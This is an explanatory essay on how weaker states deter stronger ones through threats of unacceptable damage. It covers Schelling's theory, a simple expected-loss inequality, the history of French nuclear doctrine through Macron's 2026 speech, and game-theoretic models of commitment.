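# How weaker powers deter stronger ones by threatening unacceptable damage

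## What it means for the weak to deter the strong

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by making them afraid of the consequences. A weak state can sometimes deter a much stronger one by threatening damage greater than anything the attacker could gain. France is the standard example. During the Cold War it could not have won a war against the Soviet Union, which had far more troops, territory and nuclear weapons. But it could threaten to destroy a number of Soviet cities, and French governments held that no leader in Moscow would give up those cities to conquer France. Hyland (1985), in *French Nuclear Forces*, calls this doctrine proportional deterrence, and the French phrase for it is "deterrence of the strong by the weak". President Charles de Gaulle made it national policy.

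The doctrine is meant to influence Moscow's decision whether to go to war, and it offers France very little assurance about the war itself. France might lose every battle and, after firing its missiles, cease to exist.

### Strength and the power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country that would lose a war can still frighten the country that would win it, because the power to hurt is distinct from military strength. Strength is relative, since whether an army can take or hold ground depends on the army facing it. The capacity to cause suffering does not shrink in the same way when the enemy has it too. "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not," he wrote. People in the 1960s did not believe that the Soviet Union could take Chicago from the United States,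 but they did believe it could destroy the city.

Nuclear weapons widen this gap because the first few do the most harm. In *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Stewart (1967) plotted hypothetical American deaths against the number of warheads landing on the country, up to 1,000. The curve rises most steeply at the start because so many people live close together in cities. In his example, a hundred submarine-launched missiles could kill about 30 million Americans. The figures are made up, but the shape of the curve means that a small nuclear power with a tenth of a superpower's arsenal can do much more than a tenth of the damage.

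France's threat against Soviet cities was deterrence by punishment, which means preventing an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards, whether or not the attack succeeds. Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by making it unlikely to succeed or by removing what it would gain. For example, a state might mine its mountain passes so thoroughly that an invading army would expect to get stuck there. Schaub (2009), writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, explains that denial reduces the benefits an adversary expects from defiance, while punishment increases the harm it expects. A state facing a much larger army can seldom count on stopping it, so it usually has to rely mainly on punishment.

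Both differ from compellence, the use of a threat to make another party do something or give something up. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied policy. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, and they did. Schelling tells this story in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, where he proposes the word "compellence" and gives several reasons why it is harder than deterrence. A state trying to deter can prepare its response and wait for the opponent to act, while a state trying to compel has to move first, set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough. It also has to persuade the opponent that giving in will not bring a second demand.

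A deterrent threat can be out of proportion to what it protects, because nobody has to carry it out if it works. But a threat to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is hard to believe until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late to prevent the damage. French missiles might have kept the Soviet army out of France, but they would have been nearly useless for forcing it out of Poland.

Strategists also sort threats by what the weapons would hit. Countervalue targeting means aiming at cities, industry and government, for example at the centre of Moscow. Counterforce targeting means aiming at the enemy's weapons, for example at a bomber base or a missile silo. Counterforce is of little use to a state with a small arsenal, which cannot destroy enough of a large arsenal to make a difference. Stewart adds that even a large power retaliating after a nuclear attack may find itself shooting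 at empty silos and vacant airfields. Retaliation with the forces that survive an enemy's first attack is called a second strike. For example, a submarine at sea could launch a second strike after enemy missiles destroyed its home port.

### The attacker's sum

Three quantities are enough to state the basic argument. Let V, the prize, be what the stronger party would gain by attacking. Let D, the damage, be what it would lose if the weaker party carried out its threat. Let r be the probability of retaliation, meaning the chance, as the stronger party judges it, that the weaker one really will carry out the threat. The threat deters the attack when

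r × D > V

that is, when the loss the attacker should expect is larger than the prize.

Suppose Soviet leaders value conquering France at 100 units and the cities France can reach at 1,000. If they put the chance of French retaliation at 10 per cent, the expected loss from attacking is 100, which equals the gain, so they have no reason to prefer either course. If they put the chance at 15 per cent, the expected loss rises to 150 and exceeds the gain, but at 5 per cent it is only 50 and attacking is worthwhile.

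The break-even probability is V divided by D. A state that can do ten times as much damage as it is worth to its enemy therefore needs to persuade that enemy that the chance of retaliation is more than one in ten. If it can do a hundred times as much, the chance needs to be more than one in a hundred. "Unacceptable damage" is then damage that the stronger party would not accept in exchange for the prize. It depends on how much the stronger party values the prize, so no fixed number of dead or of ruined cities defines it. A government that would not accept a given amount of damage to gain a border province might accept it if it thought its own survival was at stake.

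This calculation assumes that the attack will succeed. Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory* gives a fuller form that multiplies the benefit by the attacker's probability of achieving it. If Soviet planners gave their invasion only an even chance, the prize would be worth 50 to them and the break-even probability of retaliation would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. Denial therefore gives a weak state with a respectable army some help, even if the army would probably lose, because it lowers the attacker's chance of success.

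The sum also takes account only of average outcomes, but governments differ in how much risk they will accept. A cautious government may refuse a 5 per cent risk of losing its capital even when the arithmetic favours the attack, and a reckless one may accept 20 per cent. All the quantities are the attacker's own estimates, which the weaker party can try to influence but cannot observe directly.

The attacker's calculation leaves out what happens to the weaker party. Even if the Soviet reply to a French strike killed everyone in France, V and D would be the same. Schelling calls it a paradox of deterrence that it "need not make a critical difference how much it would hurt you too", so long as the other side believes the threat. He points to Hungary in 1956, when the West stayed out as Soviet forces put down the uprising. The Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that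 Hungary did not seem worth the risk, even though Western governments did not think the Soviets were the stronger side or would suffer less in a war. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* also reject the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than it hurts the one who carries it out.

The weaker party's losses still matter because they affect r. A French president whose country had already been invaded would have to decide whether to destroy Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviet Union could then destroy all of France's. Carrying out the threat might make no sense at that point, and Soviet leaders could work this out in advance. In a footnote on the French force, Schelling accepts that the prospect of even a less-than-mortal blow is a deterrent to the Soviet Union, but adds that "credibility is the problem". To address this problem, some French commentators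 proposed putting the force legally beyond civilian control so that nobody could have second thoughts.

Credibility is how strongly the threatened party believes that the other side will carry out its threat. Schelling noted that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia for the sake of France.

Resolve is the risk or loss that a party is willing to bear rather than give way. Schelling illustrates it with a small, feeble chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks safely past the London police with explosives in his coat. The chemist explains that the explosives protect him only because the police believe he would blow himself up rather than be arrested. A weak state that relies on punishment is in much the same position, but its threat is harder to believe because governments usually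 seem more attached to life than the chemist did.

### Five conditions

A weak party can rely on the inequality only if five conditions hold. Evidence from plans, crises, statistics and experiments bears on each condition.

1. *The damage must exceed the prize.* Since r can never be more than 1, no amount of resolve helps a state whose D is smaller than its V. Both have to be measured by the strong party's values, and these may not be the obvious ones. Debouzy (2009), in *Nuclear deterrence*, a French lawyer who had helped to draft his country's defence White Paper, thought it probable that the rulers of Iran and North Korea cared little whether their populations survived and a great deal whether they themselves did. He recalled that Saddam Hussein had built bunkers for himself and his circle and left ordinary Iraqis exposed. Against rulers of that kind a threat to cities may carry a much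 smaller D than the number of dead would suggest. The prize varies too. Debouzy argues that deterrence has to be proportional to the stake, and here V and r pull against each other: a small prize makes the arithmetic look overwhelming, but few people will believe that a state would risk annihilation over a village.

2. *The means of retaliation must survive an attack and get through defences.* In the late 1950s many commentators thought that a handful of bombs was plenty. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, each with its missile, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that Rovere had simply assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even with the bombers at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, Wohlstetter put the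 chance of one of them surviving such an attack at about one in a million. He listed six hurdles that a retaliating force must clear. It has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, get the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can study all six and exploit the weakest.

In the earlier example, suppose that a surprise attack destroys half of the French force and that defences stop 60 per cent of what remains. If damage is proportional to the number of weapons that arrive, D drops from 1,000 to 200, and the break-even probability rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Missile submarines could later survive a surprise attack much more easily than bombers on airfields, but their missiles still had to get past defences. Debouzy recounts that after the Soviet Union built a missile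 defence system around Moscow in the 1970s, Britain and France had to invest massively in penetration aids (devices that help warheads past a defence) and in multiple warheads that were harder to detect by radar.

3. *The strong party must believe the threat.* Stewart breaks belief into two questions, whether the enemy thinks the weapons will be used and whether he thinks they will hurt him intolerably. Belief need not be complete. With D at ten times V, a Soviet leader who is 85 per cent sure that France is bluffing still has reason to stay at home. What the weaker party is defending makes a large difference, and Schelling's rough dividing line is the national border: a threat to fight for the homeland is believable even when nobody utters it, whereas a government has to work at making anyone believe that it would fight for a distant territory. One way to work at it is to give up the means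 of retreat, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it.

4. *The strong party must know what would trigger retaliation.* A threat can influence a choice only if the adversary understands, in Schelling's account, which behaviour will bring on the violence and which will avert it. Sometimes the threat marks its own boundary, as a minefield or a garrison does. A nuclear missile in a submarine marks nothing, so the government has to draw the line in words, and there are costs to drawing it sharply. An opponent who knows exactly where the line runs can go right up to it. He can also cross it by steps so small that none of them seems worth a war, a method that Schelling discusses under the name "salami tactics". Stewart sees some advantage in ambiguity, which adds uncertainty to the opponent's calculations. French doctrine makes the same bet by promising a possible nuclear response to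 any violation of the country's "vital interests" and deliberately leaving the term undefined. The price is a greater risk that the strong party misjudges where the line is.

5. *Holding back must leave the strong party safe and with a tolerable outcome.* "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the implied promise that the man who stops will not be shot. Strategists call this promise assurance. The simple inequality hides it by treating restraint as free of cost and risk. Suppose instead that Soviet leaders see a 30 per cent chance of French missiles landing if they attack and a 25 per cent chance of the same missiles landing even if they do not, because they suspect France of planning to strike anyway. Attacking then adds only 5 percentage points of risk, or an expected loss of 50, and the prize of 100 is worth it. The threat is three times as believable as the break-even figure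 requires and still fails. Schelling warns that an enemy who expects to be hit in any case has more reason to attack, and to do it sooner.

Restraint can also be too harmful. If staying at peace would leave the strong party 150 worse off, through the loss of an ally, say, or the steady growth of a rival, attacking is better than waiting by 250 rather than 100, and the break-even probability rises to 25 per cent. Japan's leaders in 1941 could see that war with the United States was dangerous, but they chose it because their other options looked worse.

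## The French argument for a small nuclear force

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, the French admiral Raoul Castex published an article that already contained the main idea, that the atomic bomb might let a small country hold off a large one. Pierre-Marie Gallois, an air force officer, later said that reading it had been an epiphany. In the 1950s Gallois argued for a French bomb in articles, lectures and private briefings for politicians, including one for Charles de Gaulle in 1956. His book *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960) helped make "the equalizing power of the atom" a familiar phrase in France, although it contains only a few lines on the possibility of an independent French force.

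Building on these ideas, French governments argued that nuclear weapons make the difference in size between two countries matter much less. Even a small force could threaten damage that would outweigh what an attacker gained by conquering France. The attacker would take the threat seriously because France would be defending its own existence. France therefore needed neither an arsenal as large as the Soviet Union's nor an ally to protect it. Each step of this argument has weak points, and French strategists quarrelled over most of them.

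### The equalizing power of the atom

Gallois dated the balance of terror to 1957, when the Soviet Union developed a missile that could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion*, he believed that this balance obliged the great powers to leave each other's territory alone and, to some degree, each other's vital interests. Previously, he said, a country could start a military campaign because a fly-swatter had landed on the nose of the French consul in Algiers. He argued that between nuclear powers no victory could be worth the destruction of the war. Gallois thought this would also hold between a very large power and a medium-sized one, once the smaller country had nuclear weapons.

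De Gaulle gave the idea its best-known form in 1964. He said France would never be able to launch as many megatons as the Americans or the Russians, but the comparison did not matter much, because "a man and a country can only die but once". To deter an aggressor, a country has to be able to mortally wound him, be determined to do it, and make him believe this. The 1972 White Paper, an official statement of defence policy, concluded that a small country like France had to have nuclear weapons but, as a medium power, did not need as many as the great powers.

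De Gaulle's remark explains why a country's thousandth warhead adds so little to its threat, but in 1964 France plainly did not have enough warheads to inflict a mortal wound. The first French force, complete by 1966, consisted of 36 Mirage IV bombers with one bomb of about 60 kilotons each. A speaker in the Assemblée nationale during the 1964–65 session pointed out that these bombs were three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but that hydrogen bombs had already outclassed them. France did not successfully test a hydrogen bomb until 1968. It gained roughly the capability its leaders had been saying they required only around 1980, with one-megaton warheads on its missiles.

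De Gaulle also set a lower standard at the end of his 1956 meeting with Gallois, when he said that a French force needed only to "tear an arm" off the aggressor. A country can survive that much damage and might accept it for a large enough prize, so whether a small force is enough depends on what the two sides are fighting over.

### Proportional to the stake

French strategists called their answer "proportional deterrence". The の damage had to be in proportion to the stake, which is what the aggressor would gain by winning (the V of the attacker's sum), not to the size of the attack. In principle, a Soviet army that set out to conquer France with tanks alone could bring the same strike on Soviet cities as one that used nuclear weapons. France was a smaller prize than the United States, so it could protect itself with a smaller threat and therefore a smaller nuclear force.

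In his 1960 book, Gallois wrote that the destruction from a reprisal that reached its targets had to "at least cancel the benefits" that the aggressor expected. In the units used earlier, if Soviet leaders value the conquest of France at 100, France must be able to do 100 units of damage. But when D equals V, the break-even probability of retaliation is 1. If Soviet leaders are 90 per cent sure that France will retaliate, their expected loss is 90, so they still expect to gain from invading. Gallois's test is enough only if retaliation is certain, and he wanted it to be automatic.

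No government could guarantee that it would retaliate, and the level of damage considered necessary for deterrence soon rose. Raymond Aron, a political scientist who became the doctrine's leading French critic, had already written in 1959 of risks out of proportion to the benefits. In 1963 General André Beaufre, who later founded the first French military think tank, called for losses disproportionate to any possible Soviet gain. De Gaulle said in 1963 only that the adversary must find aggression not worthwhile, but in 1964 he spoke of risks "incommensurable" with the benefit of conquering French soil. The 1972 White Paper likewise required an immediate risk out of proportion to the stake. Requiring disproportionate damage makes the argument much stronger, because the threat can then deter even Soviet leaders who think France is probably bluffing.

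Proportional deterrence had become disproportionate, and it closely resembled massive retaliation, the policy that the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles had announced in 1954. This was probably not a coincidence, since Gallois had helped to write NATO's plan for early and massive nuclear use in the same year. When the Americans began to abandon that strategy in the 1960s, the French kept it.

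French leaders still had to decide how large the stake was, and they often measured it by France itself. De Gaulle told his ministers in January 1963 that the force would make it possible to kill as many Russians as there were French people. In 1988 President François Mitterrand still spoke of destroying an area at least as large as France. But the stake for Moscow was what it would gain by conquering France, rather than what France would lose. Measuring by France's loss usually overestimates that stake, which is the safer error, since a ruined and hostile country is worth much less to an occupier than to the people who live there. It could also underestimate the stake if defeating France would have settled who dominated Europe, since Moscow would then have gained much more than France.

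The French used the idea of proportionality to the stake to derive a rule for the size of their arsenal, which they called sufficiency. Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear analyst, explains it in an article reprinted in *Articles et documents sur la dissuasion nucléaire* (2007), a collection from the French military research centre CEREM. Even after being hit first, France needed to be able to do damage that an adversary would find disproportionate. It did not try to destroy the adversary's nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to build more whenever the adversary did. Sufficiency was also the French reason for staying out of the superpowers' arms talks, since an equal percentage cut would leave Washington and Moscow with thousands of warheads and could push France below the minimum. French governments also refused to build mass fallout shelters, because an enemy might read them as a sign that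 Paris did not trust its own deterrent.

### One blow, with one warning before it

American strategists of the 1960s wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war in stages, with pauses in which each side could reconsider. Lucien Poirier, then a colonel on the French defence ministry's planning staff, thought this approach would not work for a small power. Its threat would deter only if the enemy knew that all the damage would come in one blow.

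France's threat could deter less if it planned to retaliate in stages instead of all at once. Suppose that France can do 900 units of damage to the Soviet Union and that conquering France is worth 100. If France does all the damage at once, the Soviet Union loses nine times what it would gain. But suppose that France strikes ten times, doing 90 units of damage each time, and that after every blow Soviet leaders believe France is about to give in. Each time, they compare a further loss of 90 with a gain of 100, and it seems worth going on. France also had much less territory to lose. As Gallois put it, "France has nothing to cede that would not be herself." It also had far fewer weapons to use in such a contest.

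The weakness of relying on a single blow is that the Soviet Union could retaliate. French strategists accepted that it might destroy France, though some added that it might hold back because "one does not destroy the prize". This seems much too hopeful. A government that had just lost its largest cities would have reasons to fire back whatever French factories were worth, and it would want to destroy any remaining French weapons.

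The threat to retaliate with a single blow suited a nuclear attack on France better than a conventional invasion. France had 18 missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion, in the south-east, built as a stopgap until its submarines were ready. The French later justified the missiles by comparing them to a goat tied to a stake. To destroy them, an enemy would need a strike so large that nobody in Paris could mistake it for a limited attack. Tanks crossing West Germany would not give that signal. De Gaulle avoided promising, even in private, that France would answer a conventional attack in the same way as a nuclear one.

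Tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms meant for use on or near the battlefield, were supposed to fill the gap. The French disagreed for years about how to use them. Poirier wanted them to serve as a warning shot, a political act that would reveal whether the enemy meant to go on. General Michel Fourquet, the chief of the defence staff, said in 1969 that France should use them with the greatest possible military effect. The 1972 White Paper took a position between the two. In the mid-1970s President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing once likened the weapons to artillery. From 1976 officials again emphasised their political purpose, and in 1977 Prime Minister Raymond Barre described them as a last and solemn warning before the apocalypse. France would give only one warning, but unlike Poirier's, it was also meant to do serious military damage.

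The final warning makes the threat easier to believe, because a president might order a strike on an advancing army long before he would order one on Moscow. Suppose D is 1,000 and V is 100, and Soviet leaders invade because they put the chance of French retaliation at 5 per cent. If the warning raises their estimate to 50 per cent, their expected loss increases from 50 to 500, which is above V. But their army is already advancing by then and would have to stop or turn back publicly, so the warning is closer to compellence than to deterrence. It can also look like hesitation. Gallois, who saw deterrence as all or nothing, strongly objected to giving tactical weapons a separate role.

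French officials ruled out a second warning to try to keep the first from becoming the first step in the staged exchange that Poirier feared, but they could not guarantee this. If the tanks kept coming after the warning was fired, the president would still have had to choose between the great strike and surrender, and Soviet planners could consider that choice too.

### Vital interests and the unnamed enemy

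France reserved its nuclear weapons for the defence of its "vital interests", an expression that Gallois probably introduced into the debate. The 1972 White Paper located these interests on French territory and in its "approaches". The 1994 White Paper listed the integrity of the national territory, including the overseas departments and territories, the air and sea approaches, the free exercise of sovereignty and the protection of the population. These were only the core interests, and France left the outer limits vague. Tertrais gives several reasons for this vagueness in the CEREM collection: an adversary should not be able to calculate the risk of a particular attack, the interests change over time, and in the end the president alone decides what they are. The nuclear threat applies whatever weapons the attacker uses, so France has always refused to promise not to use nuclear weapons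 first.

De Gaulle was more specific in his secret 1964 instructions to the military chiefs, which stated that France should feel threatened as soon as an enemy violated the territory of West Germany or the Benelux countries. According to *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026), France has accepted since the 1972 White Paper that events outside its territory can affect its vital interests.

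Using the French force to protect allies is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. The French threat is supposed to be believable because France would be fighting for its existence, and the French doubted that any country would risk its own cities for another's. A French president who has to protect Hamburg is in much the same position as an American president who has to protect Paris. De Gaulle's answer to President Kennedy was that the Rhine is narrower than the Atlantic. Geography does help, since an army that had taken West Germany would be at the French border. But the argument weakens the farther east France draws the line it will defend, and leaving that line vague hides the problem more than it solves it.

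For a time the French were also vague about who the enemy was. De Gaulle wanted a force that could strike *tous azimuts*, an artillery term meaning in all directions. In 1959 he told officer cadets that France could in theory be destroyed from any point on earth, so its force had to be able to act anywhere on earth. Nuclear weapons take decades to build and stay in service for decades more, so nobody could know who the enemy would be by then. General Charles Ailleret, who had supervised the first French nuclear test in 1960 and then became head of the armed forces, publicly argued for missiles with a worldwide range.

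In private, de Gaulle gave the force another purpose, saying it was useful "as much to deter an aggressor ... as to deter an abusive protector". But this idea did not guide French weapons building for long. The French judged an intercontinental missile too expensive, and the aircraft and missiles they did build had a range of about 3,000 kilometres. These could reach the western Soviet Union but not the United States, which left little doubt that the Soviet Union was the enemy.

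### Would a president choose suicide?

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the most famous case against small independent nuclear forces in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. He called them dangerous, expensive, "prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility". He argued that a powerful enemy could find ways to counter such a force, and in a crisis might be tempted to destroy it before it could take off. Using it against enemy cities would be suicide, and using it against military targets would hardly affect the war.

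French critics made similar points. Aron argued that the force was too vulnerable and could do too little damage to be credible, and he doubted that a president would choose national suicide. He had been a close friend of Gallois but came to call him the "world champion of dogmatism". In the *Le Monde* article *La force de frappe et nos possibilités*, Faure (1963), then president of the Radical Party, also questioned how far the force could deter.

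McNamara was right that the first French force was vulnerable, because a surprise attack could have caught many of its 36 bombers on their airfields. France addressed this by putting missiles on submarines. The first missile submarine went on patrol in 1972, and Tertrais dates France's permanent ability to strike back after an attack to the arrival of two more in 1973 and 1974. France can postpone obsolescence only by continuing to spend money on the force. It has replaced its warheads several times, partly so that they can get through newer defences.

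The objection that using a small nuclear force would be suicidal is harder to answer, and the French gave several replies. Gallois applied McNamara's argument to the United States. If a country would not use nuclear weapons when it could be destroyed in return, then the American promise to defend Europe was not credible either, because Soviet missiles had been able to reach American cities since 1957. France would at least be risking its existence for its own sake. De Gaulle said in 1963 that nobody in the world, particularly in America, could say whether or how American nuclear weapons would be used to defend Europe.

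Gallois had a point about credibility, but an attacker also weighs how much damage retaliation would do. Suppose, using invented figures, that Soviet leaders value France at 100 units and expect an American strike to do 5,000 units of damage and a strike by the French force of the mid-1960s to do 300. If they think an American strike 3 per cent likely and a French one 30 per cent likely, the average damage is 150 from the American threat and 90 from the French. Only the American threat exceeds the value of France and deters them, although the French one is ten times as believable. A small force therefore needs more than a convincing motive, but it could add to an American guarantee that remained in place. Beaufre defended the French force mainly as a contribution to the deterrent power of the alliance.

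Gallois's other reply was that even a small chance of retaliation by the weak would stop an attack, because the penalty was so enormous. This is the strongest part of the French case, and it follows directly from the inequality, provided the penalty is that large. But it fits poorly with his wish for automatic retaliation. If a small chance is enough, the response does not need to be automatic, and a president who keeps the freedom to choose loses little deterrence.

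De Gaulle said in private that France was becoming as formidable as a man walking through an ammunition depot with a lighter. If the man lit it, he would blow up first, but everyone around him would blow up too. De Gaulle was thinking of the Americans as well as the Russians, because he hoped that French use of nuclear weapons would force the United States to use its own.

The French also argued that a strike would harm the Soviet Union beyond the destruction itself. General Guy Méry, the chief of the defence staff, said in 1977 that a superpower hurt by France would be at a serious disadvantage against the other superpower, and would therefore be unwilling to suffer the damage at all. In the inequality, the Soviet rivalry with the United States makes D larger. The argument is plausible, but it works only while the attacker has another strong enemy, so France could not rely on it if it faced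 the Soviet Union alone.

Méry and Poirier, who both helped shape the doctrine, conceded that deterrence of the strong by the weak might not work if France faced the Soviet Union alone. France did not expect to face it alone, since any Soviet army heading for Paris would have had to go through NATO first. But the public case for the force rested on the claim that France could protect itself without help.

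Admirers of Gallois think that McNamara eventually conceded the argument. Theatrum Belli, a French military website, treats his 1967 announcement of mutual assured destruction as an implicit admission that controlled escalation had been a foolish idea. The announcement may have vindicated Gallois on that point, but it could not settle the Ann Arbor criticism of small forces, because the doctrine was for two superpowers with thousands of warheads each. Settling that would take evidence from Moscow about how seriously Soviet leaders took the French threat.

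### Sovereignty and rank

France also wanted the bomb for reasons that had little to do with how an attacker would weigh damage against gain. Pierre Mendès-France reportedly said that a country without the bomb was nothing in international negotiations. As prime minister in 1954, he held the meeting that led to a secret weapons division in the atomic energy commission. In September 1958 de Gaulle, who had just returned to power, asked the American general commanding NATO forces in Europe whether there were American nuclear weapons on French soil and what they were for. The general refused to answer. De Gaulle believed that a country without nuclear weapons had to leave its security, and therefore its policy, to others. He also resented France's absence from the Yalta and Potsdam conferences and wanted a place beside the Americans and the British.

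In a 1996–97 article on why states build nuclear weapons, the American political scientist Scott Sagan used France as his example of a country that built them mainly for symbolic reasons. He pointed out that French governments had already taken two critical decisions before the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States badly damaged French trust in its protection by refusing to support the French and British intervention in Egypt. The objection is that these early decisions only kept an option open. The order to prepare a series of tests came in 1958, and de Gaulle then decided to build an operational force under purely French control. French leaders also had real security fears, because their country had been invaded three times in a few decades and a large Soviet army was stationed in East Germany.

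How seriously to take the doctrine depends partly on whether France wanted the force more for rank or for deterrence. Rank requires only a bomb that everyone knows about, but deterrence also requires weapons that can survive an attack and get through defences, which cost far more. De Gaulle sometimes talked as if the bomb alone would be enough. In 1960 he told the Defence Council that the force was a political weapon and that technical precision was not essential. But France went on to build hardened warheads, missiles designed to confuse Soviet defences, and submarines that could strike after a surprise attack. The desire for rank does not easily explain all that spending.

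Money also shaped the argument. Pierre Messmer, the armed forces minister, said in 1963 that aiming at cities was the only sensible option with the means France had. France lacked the intelligence to find Soviet missiles and the accuracy to hit them, and it had little plutonium or enriched uranium to spare. The argument may still be sound, but some parts of it, such as the tethered goat, look more like explanations of what France already had than reasons for building it.

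### The doctrine since 1994

France dropped much of its deterrence vocabulary after the Soviet Union collapsed. Tertrais notes in the CEREM collection that the 1994 White Paper removed the phrases "deterrence of the strong by the weak" and "anti-cities" from public language. Neither phrase fitted a world in which France's possible enemies included regional powers much weaker than itself. French officials also dropped the final warning from their statements in the 1990s. The White Paper kept the core threat of unacceptable damage, out of proportion to the stake of a conflict. France cut its spending on nuclear forces by more than half between 1990 and 1999, and in 1996 it decided to give up its land-based missiles.

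Official language about targets had started to change earlier. Giscard later wrote that he had refused to set targets as a percentage of the Soviet population, and had aimed instead at the economy and at disorganising the country's leadership. President Jacques Chirac went further in January 2006, in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. Against a regional power, he said, France did not have to choose between inaction and annihilation, because it could strike directly at the enemy's centres of power. This threat is suited to rulers who value their own survival more than their people's. It is also easier to believe, since a president might be more willing to destroy a government than a whole population. But it requires France to have more accurate weapons and to know what the rulers value.

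On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron went to the same base to announce the largest change in French nuclear deterrence since the 1990s. He said he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads and that France would no longer publish figures for its arsenal (Macron 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). According to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, this is the first increase since 1992. Macron attributed the increase to competitors' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the possibility that several adversaries might act together. He denied that he was entering an arms race and said France did not need an arsenal as large as its enemies'.

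Everything in this list is consistent with the old principle of sufficiency. If better defences stop more warheads, France needs more warheads to do the same damage, even if no other country's arsenal grows. Planning against a combination of adversaries is more demanding because France may have to threaten two countries at once with the same submarines. McNamara's warning about obsolescence still applies, and France still responds by spending more.

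Macron also changed the wording, saying that any adversary or combination of adversaries must be certain that a strike on France would bring damage from which they would not recover. At an April hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 43* (2026), Emmanuelle Maitre, a researcher at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, told deputies that the earlier expression had been "unacceptable damage" and that the new one left the substance of the doctrine unchanged. She also noted that a threshold consistent with the effectiveness of the deterrent had replaced "strict sufficiency".

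She may be right about the plans, but the new wording changes the argument. For sixty years the French had judged whether damage was unacceptable by comparing it with what an attacker stood to gain. Damage from which a country does not recover is an absolute standard, much closer to de Gaulle's mortal wound than to Gallois's test. It is a safer standard for deterrence because such damage would outweigh almost any gain. It is also more expensive to meet, and a president may find such a strike harder to order over anything less than the survival of France.

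Macron kept most of the older doctrine. He rejected any graduated nuclear response or battlefield use of nuclear weapons. In the same speech he kept the option of a single, non-renewable nuclear warning, which he described as a last chance to restore deterrence. French officials in the 1970s had emphatically rejected the idea that a warning could do this, because it sounded too much like NATO's idea of fighting a war in stages. Macron also said that France had deliberately never defined its vital interests precisely, and that its red lines could not be clear. Esprit défense's *La dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026), an issue of the defence ministry's magazine, presented the speech as a moment of "strategic clarity". The speech was clear about the damage France threatened, but much less clear about what would provoke it.

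A brochure from the Ministère des Armées lists "forward deterrence" among the changes. Forward deterrence involves European partners more closely in French nuclear exercises and deployments, but Macron insisted that the French president alone would decide whether to use nuclear weapons and what counted as a vital interest. He offered the partners no guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and make France more predictable.

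At the April hearing Olivier Zajec, a professor of strategy in Lyon, said that American arguments about national nuclear forces had changed little since the 1960s. He cited a 1961 article in which Albert Wohlstetter played down both the value of such forces and the credibility of sharing them among allies, and said that some American experts still question whether the French force is credible in practice. More warheads help answer doubts about whether the force could get through enemy defences, but not Aron's doubt about whether a president would fire them.

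## Formal models of threats between unequal opponents

Aron doubted that a French president would fire the missiles, because doing so would lead to France's destruction. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will choose, makes this doubt precise and shows why a bigger arsenal does not remove it.

In a hypothetical game with two moves, a strong state decides whether to attack a weak one. If it attacks, the weak state decides whether to retaliate or yield. If the strong state doesn't attack, both get 0. If the weak state yields, the strong one gains 100 and the weak one loses 900. If the weak state retaliates, the strong one strikes back and each loses 1,000. These invented numbers make conquest terrible for the weak state and destruction slightly worse.

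One solves such a game by starting with the last move. Once attacked, the weak state loses 900 if it yields and 1,000 if it retaliates, so it yields. The strong state can predict this. It expects to gain 100 by attacking and nothing by not attacking, so it attacks. Raising the damage, D, to a million changes nothing, because the strong state doesn't expect to suffer it. In the strong state's calculation, r is now zero, so r × D is zero however large D is.

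Suppose instead that the strong state plans not to attack and the weak one plans to retaliate if attacked. Neither can do better by changing only its own plan, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. But this equilibrium depends on the attack never coming, because the weak state would not retaliate if it did. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement, that players choose rationally at every point in a game, including points they may never reach. Quackenbush applies this requirement to the standard deterrence game in his 2010 survey *Deterrence theory: where do we stand?* The only equilibrium that meets it is the one in which the strong side attacks and the weak side concedes.

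This result depends on four assumptions: the weak state still has a choice after the attack, it would rather be conquered than destroyed, the strong state knows this, and no catastrophe happens unless a government chooses it. Strategists have tried dropping each of them.

### Taking away the choice

A weak state could build a machine that retaliates by itself. The strong state would then have to choose between peace and losing 1,000, so it would not attack. This is why Gallois wanted French retaliation to be automatic.

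The machine works only if nobody can switch it off and the enemy knows this before he attacks. If the president has a secret override, he will want to use it just when the machine is supposed to act. Delegating the decision to a submarine captain raises the same problem, because the captain must be someone who would fire when the president would not, and the enemy must believe this.

A machine can also fire by mistake. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, compares this danger to a watchdog that bites some people who are not trespassing. Suppose that the weak state would lose only 50 by yielding, and that its machine is certain to fire if the state is attacked but has a 5 per cent chance of firing if it is not. The expected loss from accidents is 5 per cent of 1,000, or 50, which equals the loss from yielding.

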